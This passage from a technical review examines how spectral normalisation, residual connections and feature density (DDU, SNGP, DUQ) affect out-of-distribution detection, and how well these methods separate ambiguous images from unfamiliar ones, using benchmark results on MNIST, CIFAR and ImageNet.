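The result rests on the strong assumption that low frequencies dominate at every layer where ReLU acts. In networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, this held for 86% of the input images but for no more than about a quarter of the feature maps after the first block. The conclusion held much more often than the assumption. With coefficients below 1, the branches brought the low-frequency versions of images closer together in every comparison Smith and colleagues made on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a coefficient of 3, they still did so in at least 98% of comparisons on Fashion-MNIST and all of them on CIFAR-10, but in only 69% in the first block on MNIST.

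Networks with larger coefficients often violated the conclusion early in training but, for reasons Smith and colleagues can't explain, mostly satisfied it later. Their analysis therefore plausibly explains why coarse differences between natural images survive even when $c$ is above 1.

It doesn't explain why spectral normalisation would help, though, because on CIFAR-10 the conclusion also held in every comparison for networks without spectral normalisation. Those networks also had the highest AUROCs in the same experiments. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.902 without spectral normalisation, 0.897 with $c = 3$ and 0.869 with $c = 0.9$. The strictest of these settings, $c = 0.9$, has the most theoretical support, but it had the lowest AUROC and the lowest accuracy (94.5%, compared with 95.8% for $c = 3$).

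Smith and colleagues also searched for collapsed pairs, using a version of the recipe above that needs less compute. They moved CIFAR-10 images by 4.47 units in pixel space while trying to keep the features fixed. The features moved by 0.89 units with $c = 0.9$ and by 0.71 with $c = 6$, which suggests that stronger normalisation makes collapse somewhat harder, although the units may not be comparable between networks.

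When they allowed only low-frequency changes to the image, the features moved even less, by 0.63 and 0.50. The theory would predict the opposite if its assumptions held. When they added a filter after every block to make low frequencies dominate, the search no longer found low-frequency changes that left the features nearly fixed, but the filters greatly reduced accuracy. Ordinary networks therefore usually preserve coarse differences between natural images, but this is not guaranteed for images chosen to defeat the network.

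### Is pixel distance worth preserving?

The theory so far has measured distance pixel by pixel, which often doesn't match what the images show. Suppose an image contains a vertical stroke of 20 white pixels, one pixel wide, on a black background. Moving the stroke one pixel to the side changes 40 pixels, so the new image is $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ away from the original, while a blank image is only $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ away. Closing the gap at the top of a 4, which might turn it into a 9, could take five pixels, a distance of about 2.2. A feature extractor that preserved these distances exactly would be bad at reading digits and would place the stroke closer to a blank image than to its shifted copy.

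Liu and colleagues state their condition in terms of a "semantically meaningful" distance, which would avoid this problem. But spectral normalisation limits only Euclidean distance. Its bounds carry over to a meaningful distance only if the two distances roughly agree for the images in question.

In the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and describe meaningful distance as a distorted version of surface distance. Noise can move a picture far in pixel space without changing its content, while adding "not" to a sentence changes its meaning but barely alters the text. They were surprised to find that spectral normalisation still helps with images and text. They also suggest data augmentation, which teaches a network which changes to ignore by training it on altered copies of its images. Unlike spectral normalisation, augmentation works only near the training images and requires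 someone to know which changes are harmless.

Postels and colleagues object more strongly that such distances aren't meaningful for images. If these methods worked because they preserve these distances, stronger regularisation should improve their uncertainty estimates. They varied the regularisation strength for DDU, SNGP and DUQ (which scores an input by its distance to the nearest class centre), training on MNIST and testing on rotated digits. Stronger regularisation did not clearly improve how well the uncertainty scores ranked correct predictions above wrong ones.

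They did find one for a method that makes the network reconstruct its input from its features, which preserves information without fixing a distance. However, the networks they tested reduced 784 pixels to 100 numbers in the first layer. Regularisation could not have preserved all distances through that layer, so the test provides little evidence about residual networks that start with a wide feature map.

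The case for preserving pixel distance is strongest when the unfamiliar images differ coarsely from the training data, as clothing does from digits. That difference is mostly in the low frequencies. Letters differ from digits in much the same ways that digits differ from one another, so preserving pixel distance would do less to separate letters from digits.

### Other ways to use or enforce the condition

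The gradient penalty, the approach in DUQ, works through the training loss. For a network with a single output $f$, it adds a term such as

$$\lambda \bigl(\lVert \nabla_x f(x) \rVert - 1\bigr)^2,$$

which is zero when a small change in the input can change the output by at most an equal amount, and some change does. The penalty is two-sided because it discourages both larger and smaller gradients. It doesn't require residual connections, but it is a soft constraint, and training applies it only at particular inputs, so nothing enforces it at a shoe. With many outputs, a single number for the size of the gradient can also be right while the network ignores most directions.

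The gradient penalty also adds computation, because training has to differentiate the gradient. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* gives DUQ's runtime as 3.5 times that of a standard Wide-ResNet, while SNGP takes about as long as the standard network.

The penalty also works poorly with residual blocks. In one dimension, if $x + g(x)$ must have a slope of 1, $g$ must have a slope of zero and the block learns nothing. Liu and colleagues warn that the penalty can also push the residual branches of a real network towards zero, and in 2022 they reported unstable training in deep residual networks. DUQ's failure to train on CIFAR-100 in some experiments is weaker evidence against the penalty, because Mukhoti and colleagues attribute it to DUQ's loss function, and Postels and colleagues to class centres that become noisy when there are 100 classes.

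SNGP uses spectral normalisation as DDU does but draws on the features differently. It replaces the final linear layer with an approximate Gaussian process that measures the similarity of two inputs by

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac12 \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert^2\right).$$

The similarity is 0.61 at a feature distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. An input far from all the training features therefore has almost no similarity to any of them, so its logits approach zero, their variance approaches its maximum, and the class probabilities become nearly equal. SNGP approximates the similarities with a fixed set of random cosine functions of the features, so prediction stays fast and still takes one pass through the network.

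Plots of two-dimensional examples show why SNGP needs both spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process final layer. The network stayed confident far from the data when it had spectral normalisation but an ordinary final layer, because an ordinary layer responds to distance from the decision boundary. It was also confident in some unfamiliar regions when it had the Gaussian process but no spectral normalisation, because the features of those regions had collapsed. These examples are a favourable case for the theory, since the network expands two inputs to 128 units and so doesn't have to lose a dimension.

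SNGP makes the two kinds of uncertainty harder to separate because it feeds unfamiliarity back into the class probabilities. A shoe and an evenly ambiguous smudge can both get high entropy, a confusion that DDU avoids by using a separate density. SNGP also relies on a fixed number of random cosine functions, which limits how much the model has to learn, so enough data in one region can remove its uncertainty everywhere. In a one-dimensional example with a gap in the data, SNGP was uncertain in the gap after training on 1,000 points, but after a million points it was as certain there as inside the data.

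A third approach is to build networks that are bi-Lipschitz by construction. An invertible residual network keeps $a$ below 1 in every branch and never reduces the dimension, so the theorem applies in full. Repeating $x \leftarrow y - g(x)$ recovers the input from a block's output $y$, because each repetition multiplies the remaining error by at most $a$. Such networks use considerably more memory and can be hard to train. Smith and colleagues consider them impractical for images larger than those in CIFAR-10.

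Keeping every dimension also makes the density harder to estimate. An invertible network for CIFAR-10 would have 3,072 features, whose density would have to be estimated from only 5,000 training images per class. Even if the features were exactly Gaussian, a density threshold set on the training data would reject nearly all new images from the training classes. With 512 features, it would reject about a third.

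## How much do these conditions matter on natural images?

Neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation guarantees that a real network keeps unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones, so how much they help has to be measured experimentally. Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on three sets of OOD photographs: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-100 (100 other classes), and Tiny-ImageNet (shrunken pictures from 200 classes). The table gives their 2021 AUROCs, averaged over 25 runs.

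| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, ordinary network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Five-network ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Five-network ensemble, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Density had the highest AUROC of any single-network method on all three sets and roughly matched the ensemble, which takes five times as much training. Accuracy was also essentially unchanged (95.97%, compared with 95.98% for the ordinary network). Tiny-ImageNet includes cats, dogs and frogs, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. High density for those pictures isn't a mistake but is scored as one, so the Tiny-ImageNet figures somewhat understate every method's performance.

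The size of the improvement depends on the architecture. On SVHN, density beat softmax entropy by 0.034 with Wide-ResNet-28-10, by about 0.02 with ResNet-110 and DenseNet-121, and by 0.01 with ResNet-50.

### Separating the ingredients

DDU differs from softmax entropy in both the score and how the network is trained. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the combinations of score and training method separately, using Wide-ResNet-28-10 and VGG-16, which has no residual connections.

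| Training set and network | Spectral normalisation | SVHN, entropy | SVHN, density | Tiny-ImageNet, entropy | Tiny-ImageNet, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | no | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.884 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | yes | 0.941 | 0.979 | 0.891 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | no | 0.858 | 0.893 | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | yes | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.833 | 0.866 |
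| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | no | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.815 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | yes | 0.854 | 0.875 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | no | 0.767 | 0.757 | 0.764 | 0.743 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | yes | 0.772 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.741 |

For the Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, density without spectral normalisation reaches 0.961 on SVHN. Feature collapse, which Postels and colleagues write makes OOD detection from high-level features impossible, evidently doesn't go that far in an ordinary residual network on these images. Adding spectral normalisation raises the figure to 0.979, which removes nearly half of the remaining ranking errors, although Mukhoti and colleagues call the difference minimal. On Tiny-ImageNet the normalisation adds only 0.005, and most of the improvement comes from replacing entropy with density.

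The CIFAR-100 results are less regular. On SVHN, spectral normalisation leaves density at 0.875 but raises softmax entropy from 0.774 to 0.854. DDU's lead over entropy is therefore 0.10 when the entropy comes from an ordinary network, but only 0.02 when it comes from the normalised one. On Tiny-ImageNet, density is worse than entropy without normalisation. Normalisation raises density from 0.781 to 0.831, only just above the same network's entropy.

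I don't know of a good explanation for this pattern. One candidate is that CIFAR-100's class covariances are singular, so the density depends on the constant added to the diagonal. Spectral normalisation can change the scale of the features, and therefore the effect of that constant.

For VGG-16, spectral normalisation changes density by less than 0.004 in either direction. This fits the theory, since VGG-16 has no shortcuts to stop distances from shrinking.

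Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections matter more than spectral normalisation. They point out that Wide-ResNet without the normalisation detects OOD images almost as well as with it, and much better than VGG-16. They may be right, but VGG-16 is a weak control because it also differs from Wide-ResNet in depth, width and accuracy (93.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0%).

VGG-16's softmax entropy is also worse than Wide-ResNet's, and by a larger margin than its density. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10 without normalisation, the gap on SVHN is about 0.09 for entropy and 0.07 for density. If the main problem were that VGG-16 loses the distances that density needs, we would expect the gap to be larger for density. The results instead suggest that Wide-ResNet simply has better features. The collapse explanation fits VGG-16 better on CIFAR-100, where its density does worse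 than its entropy, but its class covariances are also singular there.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained two networks of the same depth and width (four layers of 128 units) on a toy problem of 2,000 points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The network with residual connections and spectral normalisation had high density only near the training points, while the plain network's density didn't capture uncertainty well. The plain network apparently lacked both residual connections and spectral normalisation, so this result doesn't show which of them mattered.

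### Residual connections in other methods

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections alone, and with residual connections plus a Lipschitz constraint. It tested two methods, NatPN and DUE, but not DDU. NatPN learns a density over the features and uses it to set how much evidence supports a prediction. DUE puts a Gaussian process on the features.

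In their two-dimensional examples, the full bi-Lipschitz constraint reduced feature collapse, and they attribute most of the protection to the residual connections. This attribution agrees with Mukhoti and colleagues' interpretation and is based on a more direct comparison. The constraint helped OOD detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a dataset of tissue images.

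The constraint also made networks trained on ordinary MNIST less accurate on coloured digits. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that it makes a network keep colour in its features even though colour is irrelevant to identifying the digit. The same information could help flag a coloured digit as unusual, so detecting a change is in tension with ignoring it when predicting.

They also tried a reconstruction loss. In the toy examples, some features that didn't help separate the classes still collapsed completely. The loss made networks trained on MNIST more accurate on coloured digits, but this benefit didn't carry over to CIFAR-100, and the loss didn't improve OOD detection. A network can presumably have a low average reconstruction error while discarding a detail that varies little in the training data, and that detail may be what distinguishes an unfamiliar input.

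This limits what we can infer from Postels and colleagues' experiment on regularisation strength, in which only stronger reconstruction regularisation clearly helped. They conclude that some regularisation techniques correlate only weakly with OOD detection and with how well uncertainty tracks accuracy on shifted data. For DDU, this is evidence against the rule that more regularisation gives better uncertainty estimates, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from a moderate amount in a wide residual network, such as the improvement on SVHN.

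Charpentier and colleagues found that other design choices made a larger difference. They trained on CIFAR-100 and averaged OOD detection scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, over five datasets. NatPN's epistemic score rose from 81.8 with ResNet-18 to 89.1 with ResNet-50 and 90.2 with Swin, an image transformer. For DUE with ResNet-50, pretraining on ImageNet raised detection from 80.0 to 90.2. Some of the OOD images came from STL10, whose pictures were taken from ImageNet, so they weren't entirely new to the pretrained network. Even so, the results suggest that general feature quality matters at least as much as a constraint on distances.

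### ImageNet

The standard ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on ImageNet with ImageNet-O, which contains photographs of objects from other classes. In the 2021 version of their paper, density reached an AUROC of 0.594 with ResNet-50, 0.632 with the wider Wide-ResNet-50-2, and 0.517 with VGG-16. In the 2023 version, published at the computer vision conference CVPR, the figures are higher, at 0.713, 0.731 and 0.543. Mukhoti and colleagues don't explain the change, but accuracy and calibration error are identical in the two versions, so they probably evaluated the same networks differently.

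In both versions, density beats softmax entropy, which is close to chance (0.514 for ResNet-50 in 2023). Density also beats the mutual information of three-network ensembles for both residual architectures, though not for VGG-16. But softmax entropy is close to chance largely because ImageNet-O's creators selected images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to an ImageNet class, which makes the dataset an unusually hard test for softmax scores.

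A newer benchmark avoids this problem. In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues compared DDU with 23 other methods and baselines on ImageNet, using ResNet-50. Their "near" OOD images come from SSB-hard, which has classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's, and NINCO, whose creators inspected every image to make sure it contained no ImageNet object. Their "far" images are textures and iNaturalist photographs of species. They also ran a CIFAR-10 version with ResNet-18, where the near images come from CIFAR-100. The table gives mean AUROCs over three runs.

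| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Ordinary network, temperature-scaled | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ten-network ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

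(The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the ensemble. It takes the lowest and highest probability they give each class, and scores an input by the range of entropies compatible with those bounds.)

On CIFAR-10, the original result replicates fairly well, with density beating the ordinary network and coming close to the ensemble. On ImageNet, it does not replicate for near-OOD images. DDU's 0.681 is almost 0.10 below the ordinary network, and only two methods in the comparison scored lower. Even for far-OOD images, dividing an ordinary network's logits by a single temperature worked slightly better than DDU. SNGP, which also uses spectral normalisation, was worse than the ordinary network in all four columns.

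Density scored about the same on ImageNet-O (0.713) as on the near images here (0.681), while the softmax baseline scored 0.514 on ImageNet-O and 0.777 on the near images. The two experiments differ in training and other details, but we would expect these scores if density's lead on ImageNet-O came mostly from how the dataset's creators selected the images.

The gap between near and far images also fits the earlier argument about pixel distance. Textures differ coarsely from photographs of objects, whereas an unfamiliar dog breed differs from familiar breeds in much the same ways that familiar breeds differ from one another. The ordinary network had almost the same AUROC for near and far images.

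The class covariances are also singular on ImageNet, because it has about 1,281 training images per class and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. CIFAR-10, where density does well, has thousands of images per class for 512 features. The shortage of images is probably part of the explanation, but it also affected the ImageNet-O experiment, and the two benchmarks differ in other ways. For instance, Hofman and colleagues started from pretrained ImageNet weights and fine-tuned them for 20 epochs, so the network had learned most of its features before any spectral normalisation.

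Hofman and colleagues also measured selective prediction, in which a classifier declines to answer on its most uncertain inputs and is scored on its accuracy on the rest. On ImageNet, the area under the resulting curve was 0.928 for DDU, 0.927 for the ordinary network and 0.935 for the ensemble. They ranked DDU's predictions by softmax entropy rather than density, so its result shows only that the changes to the network did little harm to the entropy ranking.

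### Choosing images to label

Active learning experiments on natural images support density less strongly than the MNIST experiments did. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 500 at a time until they had 20,000. They report that density clearly outperformed softmax entropy and was competitive with a three-network ensemble.

Hofman and colleagues didn't find this advantage. They also started with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but added 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. Accuracy averaged over the rounds was 81.4% when DDU chose images by density and 81.9% when it chose them by softmax entropy. An ordinary network that chose images at random averaged 79.4%, and the ten-network ensemble averaged 84.3%. Density was therefore useful, but no better than softmax entropy, which it was meant to improve on.

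On a synthetic tabular dataset with five classes, choosing low-density points to label did much worse than choosing points at random, with an average accuracy of 69.3% compared with 87.5%. The network had two ordinary hidden layers and no residual connections, so this isn't a fair test of DDU as proposed. The first round also had only 100 labels for 1,024 features. The low-density points may have been outliers that did little to help the network learn the boundaries between classes. The result is still a reason to check that the features suit density before using it to choose which points to label.

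Hofman and colleagues still recommend DDU when an ensemble takes too much compute. Their results support that advice much more strongly for OOD detection on CIFAR-10 than for near OOD detection on ImageNet.

### Detection without ambiguity

None of these OOD benchmarks tests whether density and entropy separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because they don't report results for ambiguous familiar images separately. If a share $r$ of the familiar images is ambiguous, the formula used for Dirty-MNIST becomes

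$$\text{AUROC} = (1-r)\,A_{\text{clear}} + r\,A_{\text{ambiguous}}.$$

If 2% of CIFAR-10 test images were ambiguous, DDU could still get its AUROC of 0.979 on SVHN while its density ranked every ambiguous image as less familiar than every house number. The AUROC would be 0.999 against the clear images and zero against the ambiguous ones. Nobody has suggested that this happens, but the benchmark result can't rule it out. On Dirty-MNIST, where half the digits are ambiguous, the same failure would cap the AUROC at 0.5.

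The lack of ambiguity also favours scores that mix the two uncertainties. This may be why, for the CIFAR-10 ensemble that Mukhoti and colleagues trained, predictive entropy detected SVHN and CIFAR-100 images slightly better than mutual information did. Hofman and colleagues likewise suggest that CIFAR-10's lack of aleatoric uncertainty may explain why total and epistemic uncertainty worked about equally well for active learning on that dataset.

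Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, comes closer to testing the split on natural images, because pixels at the edge of an object are often ambiguous and the same picture can contain something unfamiliar. In their 2023 version, Mukhoti and colleagues applied DDU to Pascal VOC 2012, a standard set of segmented photographs, using a DeepLab-v3+ network built on ResNet-101. They treated each pixel as a separate data point and fitted one Gaussian per class, shared across all positions in the image. To justify sharing it, they showed that a class's feature means at two distant positions were much closer together than the means of different classes.

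They compared DDU with an ordinary softmax network, a three-network ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off. They measured how often confident predictions were right, how often wrong predictions were uncertain, and how often confidence matched correctness overall. DDU did best on all three measures. It took 264 milliseconds per image, compared with 876 for the ensemble and 1,577 for five passes of dropout.

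DDU had the same segmentation accuracy as the softmax network, 78.53 on the usual overlap measure. Two separately trained networks would rarely agree to two decimal places, so DDU probably used the same weights. If so, spectral normalisation did not contribute to its good performance here, although ResNet-101 does have residual connections.

All three measures concern errors, which can come from either kind of uncertainty. The evidence for the split itself is four example images. Softmax entropy was high along the edges of objects. In one image, density was low across a large patch that the network had misclassified, while entropy was high only at the patch's edges. The proposal predicts this pattern, but four images are too few to show how often it occurs, and nobody checked independently that the misclassified patch was unlike the training data. A larger test on Pascal VOC would also be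 difficult, because most of the ambiguity is in a thin band around each object that the annotators left unlabelled and evaluations normally skip.

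## When do the two signals merge?

DDU computes softmax entropy and feature density from the same features, so both signals can be wrong at once. If the feature extractor gives a shoe almost the same features as a clear 7, the shoe has high density and low entropy, and DDU labels it a clear digit. DDU can make the opposite mistake with a smudge whose features fall halfway between those of the 4s and the 9s. If few training features lie there, the smudge has low density and high entropy, and DDU labels it OOD regardless of its entropy.

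A better density model could help only with the smudge, whose features still show that it lies between two classes.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Two inputs with identical features have identical density, and Mukhoti and colleagues use this to check for feature collapse. If the densities of digits and clothing don't overlap, no clothing image has the same features as a digit. Overlap doesn't prove collapse, because different features can have the same density. The check also covers only the unfamiliar images in the test set.

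Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the out-of-distribution images. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Fur and ears are enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have both. A network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes has to separate dogs from cats, so whether a dog's features stand out depends on which classes the network had to learn.

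To estimate how common such overlap is, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of OOD images. Unlike a real detector, this classifier had training examples of both. On the hardest OOD set, ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with features from a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible for any score based on features, because a Gaussian density can separate a cluster from points that surround it on all sides and a linear classifier can't.

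Some unfamiliar images have distinctive features, but in directions that a density model doesn't emphasise. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given OOD set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and species photographs, so choosing the right directions requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images will be.

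Adding the classifier's output to the density doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues summed normalised versions of the Mahalanobis score and the highest softmax probability. The sum helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or the species photographs. When the network gives a dog the features of a cat, the softmax layer receives the same misleading input as the density model.

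These failures mostly occur on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training classes. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance-based methods easily detect far-OOD images but give many near-OOD images scores similar to those of familiar images. DDU showed the same pattern in Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet benchmark.

### Ambiguous inputs between two classes

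A simple model shows when an ambiguous input looks unfamiliar. Take two equally common classes whose features are Gaussian, with variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ directions and means a distance $D$ apart. Assume that the density model has learned these Gaussians exactly and that the training set contains no ambiguous inputs. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from an input's features to the two means. The log density is

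$$\log q(z) = \log\left(\tfrac12 e^{-r_1^2/2s^2} + \tfrac12 e^{-r_2^2/2s^2}\right) - \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi s^2),$$

and by Bayes' rule the log odds of the first class are

$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{r_2^2 - r_1^2}{2s^2}.$$

Entropy and density are therefore functions of the same two distances, but entropy depends only on the difference between their squares, while density depends mostly on the smaller distance. Postels and colleagues computed both uncertainties this way, from a class-conditional density. DDU uses a separate softmax layer for the entropy, but that layer computes the same function of the features if it has learned the right probabilities.

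At a class mean, one distance is zero. At the midpoint, both are $D/2$, and the log density is lower than at a class mean by about

$$\frac{(D/2)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{D^2}{8s^2}.$$

(The exact difference is 0.7 nats smaller, because both Gaussians contribute at the midpoint.)

Whether this loss is noticeable depends on how much the density varies among clear inputs. For a member of the first class, $r_1^2/s^2$ is a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables, which has variance $2d$. The log density includes this sum multiplied by $-1/2$, so its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 16 nats for 512 features.

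If $D = 10s$, the midpoint loses 12.5 nats, less than one standard deviation. A threshold that 99% of clear inputs exceed would reject only about 5% of ambiguous ones, assuming they vary normally in every direction except along the line between the means. The same threshold would reject half of them at about $D = 18s$ and practically all of them at $D = 40s$, where the loss is 200 nats.

We can't tell from accuracy which of these cases applies. At $D = 10s$, the best possible classifier already makes only about three errors in ten million clear inputs. A separation of $D = 40s$ is not extreme, since two random members of the same class are typically $\sqrt{2d}\,s = 32s$ apart. Neural collapse, which shrinks each class's training features towards a single point late in training, raises $D/s$ and so makes this mistake more likely.

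The assumption about normal variation matters a lot. An average clear input is about 256 nats below the density at its class mean, because it deviates a little in each of 512 directions. An input exactly at the midpoint, with no deviation in any other direction, would be only 200 nats below at $D = 40s$, so it would look more familiar than an average clear input. Real features have different variances in different directions, but if the classes share a covariance, the same formulas hold with the Mahalanobis distance between the means in place of $D/s$.

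### Training on ambiguous images

Ambiguous training images change this result because GDA has to fit them too. Each smudge between a 4 and a 9 has a label, so it contributes to the Gaussian for 4 or the one for 9. Suppose a share $f$ of each class's training features is centred on the midpoint. The class mean then moves towards the midpoint by $fD/2$, and the variance along the line between the classes becomes

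$$s^2 + f(1-f)\frac{D^2}{4}.$$

At $D = 40s$, making 1% of the training images ambiguous reduces the midpoint's loss in log-density from about 200 nats to 39. With 10%, the loss is about 4 nats, far below the normal variation of 16 nats. With 50%, an ambiguous input has slightly higher density than a clear one.

A more general limit holds for classes of any shape and at any distance from each other. If a group makes up a share $f$ of a class's training images, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the group's mean and the class mean can't exceed $(1-f)/f$, because the group itself widens the covariance. The distance can therefore lower the log density at the group's mean by at most $(1-f)/(2f)$.

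Half of Dirty-MNIST consists of ambiguous digits. If each class's ambiguous images were split evenly among the nine other digits, each group would be one eighteenth of the class, and the loss would be at most 8.5 nats. The real split is uneven, so the loss could be larger for rarer combinations. Still, DDU needs clear and ambiguous digits to overlap in density if it is to keep the ambiguous ones, and much of that overlap comes from including so many of them in the training set. The same network might reject ambiguous digits if it had seen very few in training.

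Wider Gaussians also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In the two-class model with $D = 40s$, an unfamiliar input might lie $20s$ beyond one class mean, on the side away from the other class. Without ambiguous training images, its log density is 200 nats lower than at the mean. If half the training images are ambiguous, the difference is about 4 nats, and a threshold would miss the input. The widening affects only the directions in which the ambiguous images vary. Clothing presumably differs from digits in many other directions, which would explain why it still stood out.

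Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, provide evidence from other density scores. They used autoencoders to generate ambiguous images between pairs of classes, and trained networks of four architectures on a mixture of these and ordinary images. They measured how well each score separates ambiguous or unfamiliar images from ordinary test images. The unfamiliar images were clothing for the digit classifiers and digits for the clothing classifiers. The table gives mean AUROCs.

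| Score | Digits: ambiguous | Digits: unfamiliar | Clothing: ambiguous | Clothing: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Kernel density | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

Ambiguous images score as more familiar than clear ones on both density measures. By Mahalanobis distance, an ordinary digit looked less familiar than an ambiguous one in 69% of pairs, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.31 for detecting ambiguity. Weiss and colleagues see this as a sign that such scores detect only unfamiliarity, but a score that ignored ambiguity would have an AUROC of 0.5. Values this far below 0.5 would make sense if the generated ambiguous images vary less than real ones, like the input exactly at the midpoint.

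These scores were tested only on networks whose training data included ambiguous images, so the results don't show how the scores behave without such training. In the softmax output of networks trained on ordinary digits alone, the two most probable classes matched the intended pair for only 32% of ambiguous digits, compared with 95% after mixed training. Average entropy was also lower, at 0.73 instead of 1.22, so entropy is a less reliable measure of ambiguity when the training data contains no ambiguous images.

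If the training set contains no smudges, low density for a smudge isn't clearly a mistake. The smudge is both ambiguous and unfamiliar, and training on others like it would improve the predicted probabilities. But low density isn't a reason to ignore the entropy, because the smudge would remain ambiguous after any amount of training.

Weiss and colleagues also criticise the ambiguous half of Dirty-MNIST, reporting that 37% of its images have unambiguous labels. They consider it circular to test uncertainty scores on images that Mukhoti and colleagues selected using such scores. Images with clear labels probably lie near a class mean, so including them makes it easier for the ambiguous group as a whole to have high density.

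The active learning experiment on ambiguous digits was a harder test in this respect, because its initial training set contained only clean digits. Based on the two-class model, ambiguous digits could have low density at that stage, so selecting by low density would pick many of them. This may partly explain why DDU learned more slowly there than from clean digits, although so many ambiguous images would slow down almost any method.

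### Distance to the nearest class centre

DUQ confuses ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs more directly, because its only uncertainty score is the distance to the nearest class centre. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), which introduced the method, replaces the softmax layer with a similarity to each class,

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c z - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

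where $e_c$ is the centre of class $c$, a vector of $n$ numbers. $W_c$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the highest similarity.

In a simplified case without the matrices, two class centres are at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The point (2, 0) lies between the classes, and (−2, 0) lies on the far side of the first class. Both are 2 away from the nearest centre, so DUQ gives them the same uncertainty. Their GDA log densities differ by only 0.7 nats if both covariances are the identity matrix. But DDU can still distinguish them by softmax entropy, which is at its maximum at (2, 0) and close to zero at (−2, 0).

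Training on ambiguous images doesn't remove DUQ's confusion. As Mucsányi and colleagues describe, its loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For a smudge that people label 4 half the time and 9 half the time, the expected loss for class 4 is

$$-\tfrac12\log K_4 - \tfrac12\log(1-K_4),$$

which is lowest at $K_4 = 0.5$, and the same holds for class 9. After ideal training, a thoroughly familiar smudge therefore has a highest similarity of 0.5. A shoe whose highest similarity happens to be 0.5 gets exactly the same score. In DDU, by contrast, ambiguous training images raise the density of later smudges.

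*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) measures epistemic uncertainty by the distance to the nearest centre and aleatoric uncertainty by the relative distances to all the centres. With centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0), the point (2, 0) is at distances 2 and 2, while (−2, 0) is at distances 2 and 6, so the two points get different aleatoric scores. Their epistemic scores are still equal, so any threshold on that score would accept both or reject both.

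### Measured correlations

If two estimates rank inputs almost identically, they can't identify different causes of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues split the predictive entropy of twelve methods into expected entropy and mutual information. On ImageNet, these two estimates had a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

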